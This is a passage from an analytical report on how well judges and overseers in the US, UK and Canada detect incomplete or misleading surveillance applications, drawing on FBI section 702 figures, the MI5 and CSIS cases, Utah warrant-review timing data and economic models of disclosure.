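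Until 2021 the FBI's software included section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it. The FBI then made users opt in, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Users later had to type in their reasons before searching for a US person. Since the 2024 act, they also need a lawyer or supervisor to approve the search first.

The FBI made 2,964,643 searches for US persons in the year to November 2021, a total raised by one investigation of foreign hackers. The totals for the next three years were 119,383, 57,094 and 5,518. The new default is the most likely cause of the first drop, which came directly after it, and the court saw no other apparent explanation.

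Violations became rarer too. In the National Security Division's reviews, the share of searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to under 1 percent in the year after the 2024 act. The rates in the court's opinions fell less steadily: 1.8 percent in April 2023, 4.2 percent in April 2024, 1.1 percent that September and 0.9 percent in March 2025. In the March 2025 figures, a single FBI office accounted for 46 of the 171 failures but only 396 of the 19,364 searches. The rate therefore depends a good deal on which offices the reviewers visit.

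Several bodies support the view that the FBI has reformed. The court wrote in March 2025 that the FBI "seems to be improving". The Inspector General's office concluded that the widespread violations of a few years earlier had apparently stopped, but cautioned that one year was too short to show lasting change. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, put compliance with the latest rules at 98.5 percent. House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than fifty reforms in the 2024 act.

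Some officials told the Inspector General's staff they now worry that agents might be skipping searches they should make, because of the paperwork or for fear of the penalties for a bad search, which some call "FISA jail". No agent who made searches said they were reluctant themselves.

### The filter outside the count

The FBI's main database for section 702 material had an "advanced filter function". An agent could choose a case number, or a target's phone number or email address, and open a list of "participants" who had been in contact with that target. The drop-down version also showed how often each participant appeared. The agent could then choose a participant, who might be an American, and read that person's communications with the target.

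Justice Department lawyers do not have access to the database, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it. They learned of the filter in about August 2024 and told the court promptly. After an investigation, they concluded that choosing a participant was a new search, with that person's account as the search term. The software had not treated it as one, so it had not prompted agents to give a reason or get approval, and it had kept no record that the lawyers could check. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, then rebuilt it to log each use and switched it back on later that year.

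The National Security Division estimated that "most, but not necessarily all" of these searches would have met the search standard if the original search did, because each was narrower than the original. But narrowing a search can exclude the messages that justified it, which weakens this reasoning. For example, ten important messages can justify a search that returns a thousand, but the messages of one American among the target's contacts may include none of the ten.

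The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the true number of searches in 2024 is "unknown and likely unknowable", and that the reported rise in compliance cannot be taken at face value. Just Security, a law and policy site, raises the same objection for 2025.

The critics have a stronger case against the compliance rate than against the fall in searches. The filter is unlikely to have hidden enough searches to explain a drop from nearly three million to a few thousand. But the logged total for 2024 was so small that including a few thousand missing searches could have doubled it. The reviewers also start from logs that the FBI supplies, so they could not have counted an unlogged search as a violation.

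Agents also decide which searches to label as concerning US persons, and the 2024 act requires audits only of searches with that label. In a December 2024 quarterly report, the government counted 2,275 FBI searches with that label and 56 searches wrongly recorded as not concerning a US person. The National Security Division also samples searches without the label, which gives it some chance of catching wrong labels.

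*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that the FBI reported 7,413 searches for US persons in 2025. That was 34 percent more than the year before, though intelligence officials said the number had "slightly increased". The rebuilt filter may explain part of the rise, since its uses now count as searches.

### The ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the court approved section 702 surveillance for another year but objected to filter tools at several agencies. The opinion was still secret in late November. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* bases its account on two anonymous sources and unclassified talking points. One source said the judge was concerned about tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to sift raw data. The *New York Times* reported that the agencies would have to re-engineer the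 tools, because narrowing a foreign target's messages to those exchanged with a particular American amounts to a search for that American.

According to the talking points, the court found that the "proposed approach" for certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". The government had until 16 April to correct the problem or appeal. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* reported, citing one anonymous source, that the Justice Department was appealing. Appeals from the FISC go to a special court of review, whose opinions can also stay secret for months.

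Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the intelligence committee, wrote to other members of Congress that the ruling had revealed "major compliance problems" and that the administration had not fixed them (his office published the letter). He has also warned of a secret legal interpretation that affects Americans' privacy. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) points out that some reporters wrongly treated the two as the same.

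### Breaking the rules and misleading the court

The FBI's use of its filter clearly broke the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping, but it is harder to tell how far the FBI also misled the court. An agency can break a search rule and report it candidly, or describe its software wrongly without knowing it.

The court-approved procedures required a record of every search term concerning a US person, but the software did not keep one when agents used the filter. This mismatch was a system misdescription, though probably an innocent one, since officials had at first regarded the filter as a way of narrowing results they already had. In April 2024 the judge had cited the "striking" fall in FBI searches as a sign that the bureau had become less intrusive. If agents were already using the filter, the judge was relying on an incomplete count.

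The Justice Department's conduct after August 2024 looks much better than the NSA's in 2016. The department told the court about the filter before it had finished investigating, and in its March 2025 opinion the court treated the episode as a compliance problem and did not criticize the department's candor. But the government had also filed a supposedly final notice that some automated NSA searches complied with the rules. In the same opinion, the judge found that conclusion not fully supported and ordered more information.

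The public evidence about the March 2026 ruling fits more than one account. The Brennan Center argues that the FBI was using another, similar tool in violation of the 2024 act, this time "seemingly with DOJ's blessing." But the phrase "proposed approach" suggests that the government had described the tools to the court and asked it to accept them. If so, the judge rejected a legal argument that the government made openly, and nobody misled the court. It would be much worse if the agencies had run the tools for months without telling the court, since the Justice Department had already concluded that a very similar filter produced new searches. Only the opinion or the government's filings could settle which account is right.

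### A secret ruling in place of an expired law

Section 702 has expired, but according to the Congressional Research Service, its rules and the court's oversight still apply while the March ruling remains in force. However, the 2024 act's requirement that the Justice Department audit every FBI search for a US person was due to end on 20 April 2026. The Inspector General's office had urged the department to continue the audits after that.

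In May the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the March opinion within 15 days, so that senators could read it before voting on section 702. The deadline passed without a release, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The 180-day legal limit for declassifying the opinion ran out in September. In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, along with the names of the officials responsible, according to VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), which cites WIRED.

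EPIC asked for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October and sued on 24 November, after the Office of the Director of National Intelligence failed to respond. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, were pushing to restore section 702 before the new Congress takes office. Congress could therefore vote on the law before the public can read the court's latest findings on how agencies have used it.

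## Misled approvers in the United Kingdom and Canada

British law requires two approvals from outside the agency for an intrusive warrant, such as one to intercept someone's calls. A minister (the Secretary of State) issues the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the minister's decision. Until this "double lock" took effect in 2018, ministers decided alone. The commissioners work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who, unlike the American surveillance court, has inspectors who can visit the agencies and read their files.

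### MI5's data store

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, may keep material it collects under a warrant only for as long as it needs to. A minister must be satisfied that MI5 has arrangements for deleting material it no longer needs, so inaccurate information about MI5's computers can undermine every warrant whose results are stored on them.

For years MI5 did not properly apply its deletion rules in one part of its network, identified in public documents only as the "technology environment". Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. The tribunal's judgment, *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), uses MI5's internal papers to work out what MI5 knew and when.

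A November 2014 minute recorded that MI5 kept a vast amount of data it did not need. A later, undated paper likened much of the system to "wild west" spaces. A March 2017 paper concluded that MI5 could not give outsiders enough assurance that it was handling information lawfully. In October 2018 the Executive Board learned at a briefing that the system was not handling data as the law required.

The Home Office, which oversees MI5 on the Home Secretary's behalf, received a much vaguer account. From December 2016, MI5's reports mentioned a "red" risk of breaking the law on handling information, but officials never found out which legal duties were at risk. Henry Hirsch, the official responsible until January 2019, testified that he understood a risk on the register to mean something that might go wrong later. In 2018, as the new law came into force, MI5 wrote twice that it would be ready to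 comply in full.

On 18 October 2018 MI5 told the Home Office that it no longer needed to brief the Commissioner, because the risk had dropped to "amber". Twelve days later a paper for MI5's board warned that the Commissioner might refuse further warrants until MI5 fixed the problem. In December a senior MI5 official urged the board to report the problem as soon as possible, arguing that MI5 would face censure and calls to curb its powers if the Commissioner or the tribunal found out first. The Commissioner's power to refuse warrants therefore gave MI5 a reason to keep quiet, despite the risk of being found out.

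MI5 finally briefed the Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, on 27 February 2019. His inspectors arrived on 18 March. On 5 April he ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully and that warrants had been approved on an incomplete understanding of the facts. The failure went back more than four years. He warned that commissioners would probably reject future applications unless MI5 could show it would handle new material lawfully.

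### What the tribunal did and declined to do

The tribunal held that ministers had issued unlawful warrants from late 2014 until Fulford's ruling. In search warrant cases, the strict duty of candor includes telling the approver what the absent person would want to say. The government had argued that this duty did not apply to MI5's requests to ministers, but the tribunal disagreed, because the person affected may never learn of the warrant. MI5 had to report serious and longstanding breaches, though not every breach.

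The tribunal also blamed the approver, finding that it was irrational of the Home Secretary, after repeated warnings, not to ask how large the problem was. In their opinions on the NSA's programs, American courts did not fault any judge or official for accepting too little information.

The government also argued that ministers would very probably have issued the warrants anyway. The tribunal would not assume this, because the decisions stretched over years and ministers might have refused some of the warrants. This approach was stricter than that of the US Justice Department, which rechecked its own applications and concluded that none of the errors had eliminated probable cause.

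But the tribunal would not quash the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, saying this would seriously damage national security. It reasoned that MI5 had been entitled to collect the material and had kept only a small proportion of it too long, and it saw no evidence that anyone had been harmed. It awarded no compensation and blamed no individual, calling the episode a "widespread corporate failure". It had no evidence that officers had tried to hide information, though it noted that Fulford had called the lack of disclosure inexcusable.

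Liberty and Privacy International also challenged the oversight system, saying that it relied on MI5 to report its own failings. The tribunal rejected this, citing how vigorously the Commissioner had acted once he knew of the problem. His response is good evidence that the system can correct a known problem, but weak evidence that it can find one. An earlier commissioner inspected MI5 on 26 November 2014, eight days after the minute about unneeded data, and judged its compliance good. The tribunal accepted that MI5 had answered the commissioner's questions properly, given what it then knew. If so, even an honest agency and a diligent inspector can miss a fault that the agency has not yet understood.

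### Agent X

In early 2022 the BBC planned to name a man it accused of being a violent extremist who had abused two partners and used his work for MI5 to terrorize one of them, known as "Beth". The Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying him. MI5's policy is neither to confirm nor deny that anyone is an informant, and a senior officer, "Witness A", testified that MI5 had kept to this policy with the BBC reporter Daniel De Simone. The testimony was false, because MI5's head of communications had told De Simone in June 2020 that the man was an MI5 informant, according to the Divisional Court's judgment in *HM Attorney General v BBC* (2025).

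This case had an opponent in court, unlike a warrant application. In the secret parts of the hearings, special advocates (lawyers with security clearance) represented the BBC's interests. When they asked MI5 about its dealings with De Simone, MI5 repeated the false account with more detail. De Simone's statement did not mention the disclosure. The court learned the truth only because he later found notes and recordings of the conversations.

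Long before this, the Commissioner's inspectors had correctly concluded that MI5 had disclosed the man's role to the BBC. They had examined MI5's file on him in August 2022, according to a statement by the Commissioner's office, IPCO (2025). MI5 saw a draft of their report in February 2023 and firmly denied the disclosure. The Commissioner, by then Sir Brian Leveson, asked for documents from the time. MI5 had none to offer but sent copies of the evidence it had prepared for the High Court, and IPCO removed the finding.

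The false testimony had been used as proof that it was accurate. IPCO says that whether MI5 had disclosed the man's role was not material to its review, because MI5 should have kept a clear record either way, and the final report criticized the missing records. That was a sensible view of an inspector's job, but IPCO now had a copy of MI5's court evidence, and its inspectors had concluded from MI5's own file that the evidence was wrong. If IPCO had kept that finding, the courts might have learned of the problem well before De Simone produced his recordings.

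MI5 commissioned an internal investigation and another by an outside lawyer. Both concluded that there had been a series of mistakes but no deliberate attempt to mislead the court. On 2 July 2025 the High Court found serious procedural flaws in the investigations and refused to rely on them. It postponed a decision on contempt of court and recommended a new inquiry under the Commissioner. It also told agencies that a witness who speaks for an organization must name the people who supplied the facts and say how far anyone has checked those facts.

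Four weeks later the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which MI5 had also misled in a case brought by Beth, gave its own ruling. It called for "unannounced inspections" to test whether public bodies were telling the truth, according to *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* (Centre for Women's Justice, 2025).

Sir John Goldring, Leveson's deputy, led the new inquiry and reported in July 2026. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarizes his finding that an officer knew throughout that he had broken the policy and never reported it. Others at MI5 also knew. MI5's lawyers assumed that the staff who supplied facts for witness statements understood their duty of candor, so they did not explain it. Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026) adds that Goldring found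 one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies" and another had misrepresented what he had been told.

The two investigations that MI5 commissioned found only mistakes, but the one that the Prime Minister ordered found lies. This is another reason to be cautious about the NSA's own account of its alert list, though it doesn't prove that the NSA lied.

MI5 apologized to Beth and paid her compensation. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, its director general or any individual officer would not be in the public interest, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). The court left the police free to pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors. Green, in *Spies and judges*, reads this as a ruling that it was not in the public interest to hold the security service to account.

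### Canada's three rulings

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) needs a minister's approval and then a warrant from a specially designated Federal Court judge, who normally hears only from the government. These judges have found three times since 2013 that CSIS breached its duty of candor.

The 2013 ruling concerned warrants to intercept the communications of Canadians abroad. CSIS had told the court that Canada's electronic spy agency would intercept them from inside Canada, but not that it would also ask allied agencies to help. Justice Richard Mosley, who had issued the first of these warrants in 2009, became suspicious when he read the annual report from the electronic spy agency's watchdog. He called the government's lawyers back to court, appointed an amicus, and concluded that CSIS had deliberately withheld the plan to use allied agencies.

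In 2016 Justice Simon Noël ruled that CSIS had for ten years illegally kept data about communications unrelated to any threat, much of it about people who were not targets. CSIS had collected the data under the court's warrants without telling the judges about the center that stored and analyzed it. Here, too, the court learned of the practice from a watchdog's annual report.

The 2020 ruling was about how CSIS got its information. To learn about Canadians who went abroad to fight for Islamist groups, CSIS had paid a person it knew to be facilitating or carrying out terrorism. It then relied on information from such operations in warrant applications. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, the trial judge, Patrick Gleeson, found that CSIS did not disclose that its methods had probably broken the law against financing terrorism.

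Noël had already noticed the issue in one warrant case. In January 2019 CSIS identified three affected applications and promised to look for more. Three judges heard the matter together, and the government conceded that it had breached its duty in three files. Gleeson attributed the breach mainly to institutional failures, made worse by some questionable individual decisions. CFJC Today's *Federal Court of Appeal sides with government in CSIS warrant appeal* (2021) reports that the appeal court later overturned parts of the ruling to protect the confidentiality of legal advice.

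One of Gleeson's explanations also fits MI5, and the British tribunal quoted it at length. Canadian officials had graded an operation that plainly broke the law as a "high legal risk", which let managers weigh the illegality against the expected benefits. Gleeson thought this might also have kept the people preparing warrants from noticing that the information was tainted. Officials in both countries recorded and circulated the problem, but the word "risk" made an existing breach look like a future possibility. A search of the files for material facts could miss such an entry unless the reviewer knew that "risk" might describe a breach already under way.

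Gleeson called for an outside review, and the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, a federal watchdog, reported its findings in 2022. It said that CSIS and government lawyers had struggled to organize themselves to meet their obligations to the court. CSIS had never treated preparing warrants as specialized work that requires training and experience. The agency also thought that the government lawyer assigned to challenge each draft was not thorough enough, and it proposed giving the job to an independent lawyer who would argue as a defense lawyer might.

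### Who could have found the missing fact

| Case | Who held the missing fact | How it came out | Would a second approver or an amicus have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI5's data store | MI5's managers; the Home Office had a vague version | MI5 reported it, and inspectors established the facts | No, not from the warrant papers |
| Agent X | MI5 staff and the BBC reporter | The reporter's notes and recordings | Special advocates asked and got a false answer; inspectors saw it in the file |
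| CSIS, 2013 | CSIS and its lawyers | A watchdog's annual report | Perhaps, by asking who else would intercept |
| CSIS, 2016 | CSIS | A watchdog's annual report | Probably not, unless they asked what became of old data |
| CSIS, 2020 | CSIS managers who approved the operations | A judge noticed it in a warrant case | Yes, a judge did |

The MI5 case is the clearest test of whether a second approver helps. From 2018, a Judicial Commissioner reviewed each warrant after the minister approved it, but both relied on MI5's assurance about its computers, so the second approval added little.

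An amicus can ask better questions, and the 2013 case might have gone differently if one had been there from the start. But the special advocates in the Agent X case asked the right question, as did the Justice Department lawyer who asked about Carter Page's contacts with another agency, and both got wrong answers from people who had, or could have found, the right ones. IPCO's inspectors did better because they could open the file, but they lost that advantage when they accepted an assurance instead of a document.

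Like the NSA opinions, these cases cannot show how often approvers are misled. Even the known failures are hard to count. The British tribunal thought it would be impractical to identify which warrants MI5's data problem had made unlawful, so the problem could count as one error or a very large number.

The cases also don't show which country's system is more honest. Canada's three rulings could mean that CSIS is unusually careless in what it tells judges, or that the judges are unusually alert and read the watchdogs' reports. The Agent X affair came to light because a reporter had kept his notes and recordings. Without them, MI5's evidence would probably still stand, and Britain would have one fewer known case even though its agencies had behaved the same way.

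## How closely judges review one-sided requests, and what theory says review can achieve

Known failures are a tiny share of the requests that judges approve. The public knows little about the rest beyond how many requests judges granted, how many they changed and, in one American state, how long they spent on each.

### Three minutes in Utah

The best data on how long judges spend on requests concern ordinary police warrants. Utah police request search warrants through an electronic system that records to the second when an officer submits a sworn statement (the affidavit), when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) analyzed 33,465 requests sent to about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. They measured the time from opening to decision, which overstates reading time because a judge may open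 a request and then take a phone call, and because an approving judge also has to issue the warrant within that time.

The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and more than one in ten took a minute or less. The median was 2 minutes and 50 seconds for approvals and 6 minutes and 54 seconds for denials. Judges approved 89.9 percent of requests on first submission and denied 6.2 percent, and officers withdrew the rest. Officers can revise and resubmit requests, and judges eventually approved about 98 percent of those that officers did not withdraw for good.

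The researchers think judges take longer over denials because they start by expecting to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but a judge who denies a request must also give a reason, which takes time.

A typical judge had time to read the facts in an affidavit once but not to think about them for long. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges probably read legal text faster, and they can skip the standard passages. The researchers used a language model to extract the factual part of each affidavit, which had a median of 465 words, or about two minutes' reading. The true figure is somewhat higher because the model tended to miss some facts.

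If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take longer to review. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude from this and the reading speeds that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Even after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases, the slowest approval took 43 hours, presumably because the judge had left the request open. A few cases like that can drown out the relationship between length and time in all the others. When the researchers controlled for the judge, the type of crime and other factors, every 600 extra words added about a minute. The medians for different crimes also rise with length:

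| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median time to approve | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle, including drunk driving | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

These speeds, worked out from the two medians, are fast but possible for a trained reader. They suggest that a typical judge read most of a typical affidavit.

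Individual cases are better evidence that some judges leave affidavits unread. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night search based on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words. Another took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of a rose gold iPhone with a broken screen protector, and the warrant did not say whose phone it was or where to find it.

Judges also differed a lot. Within a single district, some approved nearly every request while others approved less than 80 percent, and some took seven times as long as their colleagues. Several officers told the researchers that they held requests back until a more favorable judge came on duty. If officers do this often, strict judges see fewer of the weak requests, so the differences in strictness may be larger than the approval rates suggest.

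### Two sets of figures for one court

The FISC does not publish review times. Two official annual counts of its decisions give very different impressions. The Department of Justice counts only final applications. In 2025 it filed 254 for wiretaps, secret searches or both. The court approved all 250 that included a request for electronic surveillance, changing the proposed order in eight.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which Congress has required since 2015, also counts drafts that the government dropped after learning that the court would not grant them, and changes that the court's review led to before the final filing. The table gives these counts for individual wiretaps and searches.

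| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Order modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

One application from 2024 was still pending at the end of that year. Depending on when the count starts, the court either approved every application in 2025 or sent back more than a third. The share it modified rose by half in a year. Outsiders can't tell whether the judges became stricter or the requests became weaker.

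The change in counting also explains part of an apparent surge in refusals in 2017. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part that year, after rejecting 21 in the previous four decades. The older total included only final applications. Still, the court refused many applications in 2017 by any standard, and that year it also approved all three renewals of the surveillance of Carter Page.

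According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, a modification is a substantive change to the order, such as a shorter period, a new reporting duty or a different description of the target. If the court's questions lead the government to add facts supporting probable cause but the order stays the same, the request does not count as modified. The totals therefore don't show how often judges find gaps in the government's account. The first Page application would probably count as granted, although the court's questions had led the government to clarify its text.

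The closest available figure comes from a letter that Judge Reggie Walton, then presiding over the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, sent to Congress in October 2013. From July to September that year, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters, either to the information the government provided or to the powers the court granted. The figure excludes corrections of typing errors. Walton warned that most of these exchanges were informal, so deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call".

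Walton counted added facts and narrowed powers together, so it is unclear how often the court's questions brought out new facts. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor quoted by the technology magazine CIO, called the data "practically useless" without more detail about the changes, and doubted that the court pushed as hard as it should.

### Weak review or a good filter

High approval rates have two obvious explanations. Judges may be approving requests they should refuse, or officers and government lawyers may be dropping weak requests before a judge sees them. Texas Public Radio (2013) found support for both in Walton's letters. The court had demanded changes to about a quarter of requests, but its staff met government lawyers up to two or three times a week, which a critic could see as too close a relationship.

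Walton argued that the familiar 99 percent approval rate ignored requests the government had changed or abandoned earlier. He added that judges refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps even less often, with five refusals out of 13,593 requests from 2008 to 2012. The wiretap figure gives some support to the filter explanation, because prosecutors know that a defense lawyer may later challenge a criminal wiretap and so have good reason not to file a weak request. But refusals would also be rare if both kinds of judge were lenient.

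Approval rates don't show how closely judges review requests, because nobody knows how many requests deserved refusal. To get a sense of this, de Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen requests that judges had approved. Roughly as they had expected, most approvals were justified and a few were not. In one weakly supported request, an officer wanted DNA samples from two people in a car, and the only important fact in the affidavit was that police had found a stolen gun under a seat. The researchers could not compare the approved requests with refused ones, because Utah does not keep the text of refused requests.

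The filter worked in the Page case until Christopher Steele's reports arrived. The reports looked like stronger evidence to the FBI's lawyers, who had no way of knowing how unreliable they were.

Both explanations are about whether the facts in a request are strong enough, and have little bearing on whether they are complete. A judge who refused half of all requests would still approve the ones that looked strongest, and an applicant can make a request look stronger by leaving out facts that weaken it. If judges become stricter without getting more information, applicants gain more from leaving those facts out.

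### How true reports can mislead

Economists have studied what a decision maker can learn from someone who wants a particular answer. Their models are much simpler than a real court, but they show which conditions a safeguard depends on.

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the results fully and truthfully.

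The same reasoning applies to surveillance. Suppose that 30 out of 100 targets are foreign agents. Without any investigation, the judge refuses all 100 requests because each target is only 30 percent likely to be an agent. With a perfect investigation, the judge approves 30. But the applicant can get more approvals with a cruder test that flags all 30 agents and 30 of the 70 innocent people. The test might be whether the target has met officials from a certain embassy, as the agents and many business travelers have.

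The test flags 60 people, and 30 of them are agents. The judge knows how the test works, calculates that a flagged person is 50 percent likely to be an agent, and approves all 60 requests. (If a judge might refuse at exactly 50 percent, the applicant can use a test that flags 29 innocent people instead of 30.) The applicant has doubled the number of approvals without misstating or omitting anything, and the judge has reasoned correctly.

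The highest approval rate the applicant can reach is the share of real agents divided by the confidence the judge requires, here 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 60 percent. If the judge required 75 percent confidence, the rate would fall to 40 percent. If the judge required only 30 percent, the applicant would get every request approved without investigating. Courts do not define probable cause as a percentage, but it requires much less than proof, so the applicant's task is fairly easy.

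The judge gains nothing from the investigation in this example. A judge who refuses everyone is wrong about the 30 agents, and a judge who approves the 60 is wrong about 30 innocent people, so both make 30 mistakes.

The model depends on the judge knowing how the applicant investigated and seeing every result, but a FISC judge sees only the facts the government puts in the application. FBI informants recorded Page denying key allegations, in effect a test that came out in his favor, but the judges did not learn of it. An applicant who can hide results as well as choose tests can do better than 60 percent against a judge who trusts the application.

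The model is too pessimistic in another respect. Its prosecutor does not care who is guilty, but an FBI squad with few agents and translators has good reason not to spend months listening to an innocent person. The more the squad wants to find real spies, the more it will want a precise test. This incentive helps less when the agents are already convinced the target is a spy, because they will not think they are wasting their time.

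Neither an accuracy review nor a completeness review would find a problem in any of the 60 approved requests, since each one is true and omits nothing in the file. The remedy is to have someone other than the applicant choose some of the tests. The Woods procedures do this to a small extent by requiring certain database searches regardless of the agent's opinion of them, and a FISC judge can demand further information before ruling.

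### When silence gives the applicant away

An older result is more encouraging. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie.

Suppose product quality runs from 1 to 10, and buyers at first assume a silent seller's product is average, about 5.5. Every seller with a 6 or better will then show proof. Buyers work out that the remaining products rate between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 show proof too. The seller with a 3 follows, then the seller with a 2, until only the seller with a 1 is silent and buyers can infer that its product is the worst.

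A judge could use the same logic. If an application doesn't state whether an informant has ever given false information, the judge assumes that the informant has. Any agent with a reliable informant will then say so, and the judge learns the truth in every case without opening a file.

This works only if the judge knows that the agency has the information, the agency cannot lie about it, and the judge assumes the worst. The first condition holds for standard subjects such as an informant's record, because the FBI keeps files on its own informants. The second failed in the Page case, where the government described Steele's record wrongly. The third is doubtful, because one of the 29 audited FBI applications lacked the required statement about an informant's reliability, and the surveillance went ahead even though any reader could have noticed the gap.

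### When silence reveals nothing

Ronald Dye explained in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why company managers can get away with withholding bad news. Investors do not know whether a manager has any news. A manager with none is also silent and cannot prove this, so investors cannot assume that every silent manager is hiding bad news.

An invented example shows how this protects an applicant. Out of 100 surveillance requests, 80 come from agents who know of nothing in the target's favor, and these targets are 70 percent likely to be spies. The other 20 come from agents who have found a fact that cuts the likelihood to 10 percent but leave it out. All 100 requests look alike to the judge. The targets are 58 percent likely to be spies on average (0.8 × 70 plus 0.2 × 10), so a judge whose threshold for approval is 50 percent approves every request, including 20 that the judge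 would refuse if the agents had disclosed what they found.

The judge in this example knows that a fifth of the agents are hiding something but is still right to approve, because refusing everyone would mean turning down 80 good requests. The average would fall below 50 percent only if more than a third of the agents hid such a fact. Concealment is therefore safest for an agent when few others do it, and a court that generally receives honest applications is the least protected against dishonest ones.

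Dye's condition fits most of the omissions investigators have found. A judge can expect a statement about an informant's reliability but has no reason to expect a memorandum from another agency about its past dealings with the target. The judges who approved the surveillance of Page did not know such a memorandum existed, so they could not have drawn any conclusion from its absence.

In Dye's model, chance determines whether the manager has any news, but what an agency knows depends partly on how hard its people look. The 2024 certification covers only what the person signing it knows, and a rule that punishes concealment but not ignorance gives agents a reason not to look.

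The model also assumes that applicants understand their own information. The NSA staff who misdescribed the alert list to the court apparently did not understand theirs, so even a very suspicious judge would have had to ask for someone to examine the software.

Someone with access to the case file can find out whether the agency held an unfavorable fact, which the judge cannot do. Completeness reviews therefore address the problem Dye identified. They need not cover every application if agents think a review is likely enough and would face consequences if caught.

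### Paying someone to look for the other side

The FBI currently expects the case agent both to build the case for surveillance and to gather the facts against it. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why this is a bad arrangement even when the person is unbiased.

In their model, a decision can move in one of two directions or stay where it is. There may be evidence for each direction, and finding it takes work. Nobody can see how hard an investigator works, so the investigator's reward depends on whether the decision moves. Evidence for only one direction moves the decision, but evidence for both cancels out and leaves it unchanged.

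Suppose each search has a 30 percent chance of finding evidence. An investigator who searches on one side has a 30 percent chance of a reward. Searching on both sides raises this only to 42 percent, because evidence found on both sides cancels out and earns no reward. The second search takes as much work as the first but adds 12 percentage points instead of 30. If each search had a 50 percent chance of success, the second would add nothing. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides is also tempted to suppress the evidence for one side to get the reward.

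Now suppose two advocates each search on one side, and each is rewarded only if their own side wins. Searching adds 21 percentage points to an advocate's chance of a reward (the 30 percent chance that the search succeeds, times the 70 percent chance that the opponent finds nothing). If each search has a 50 percent chance of success, it adds 25 points. The court can therefore get both searches done for smaller rewards, and if one advocate hides an inconvenient fact, the other may find it.

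The case agent has worse incentives than the single investigator in the model. A refusal just leaves things as they were, so an agent who clears a target does not win an opposite decision. If success means getting the order, searching for facts in the target's favor can only lower the agent's chances. The arrangement therefore relies on agents being conscientious enough to search anyway.

Dewatripont and Tirole's model assumes that each advocate can search for evidence. The FISC's outside lawyers mostly cannot, and the law directs the court to appoint them mainly for novel legal questions and the yearly review of section 702. In 2024, a year with 352 applications, the surveillance courts made seven appointments, of five people, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. An advocate with almost no chance of finding a fact provides almost none of the benefit in the model, even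 if the advocate argues well and, like the special advocates in the Agent X case, asks the right question.

The Justice Department lawyers who do completeness reviews can read the case file, but they work for the department that filed the application and gain nothing by finding a fact that would have led the court to reject it. The model implies that a lawyer with the same access, whose job was to argue for the target, would search harder.

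Such a lawyer would also raise weak objections, slow urgent cases and add one more person who knows the secrets. The model leaves out these drawbacks. It also can't settle whether two opposing advisers help a judge more than one does, which is a question for experiments, including recent ones with AI advisers. But the FISC has a small caseload. The government filed 254 final applications for wiretaps and searches in 2025, about five a week, while Utah's judges were receiving more than 30 warrant requests a day.

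## AI-drafted police reports, warrants and court papers in use

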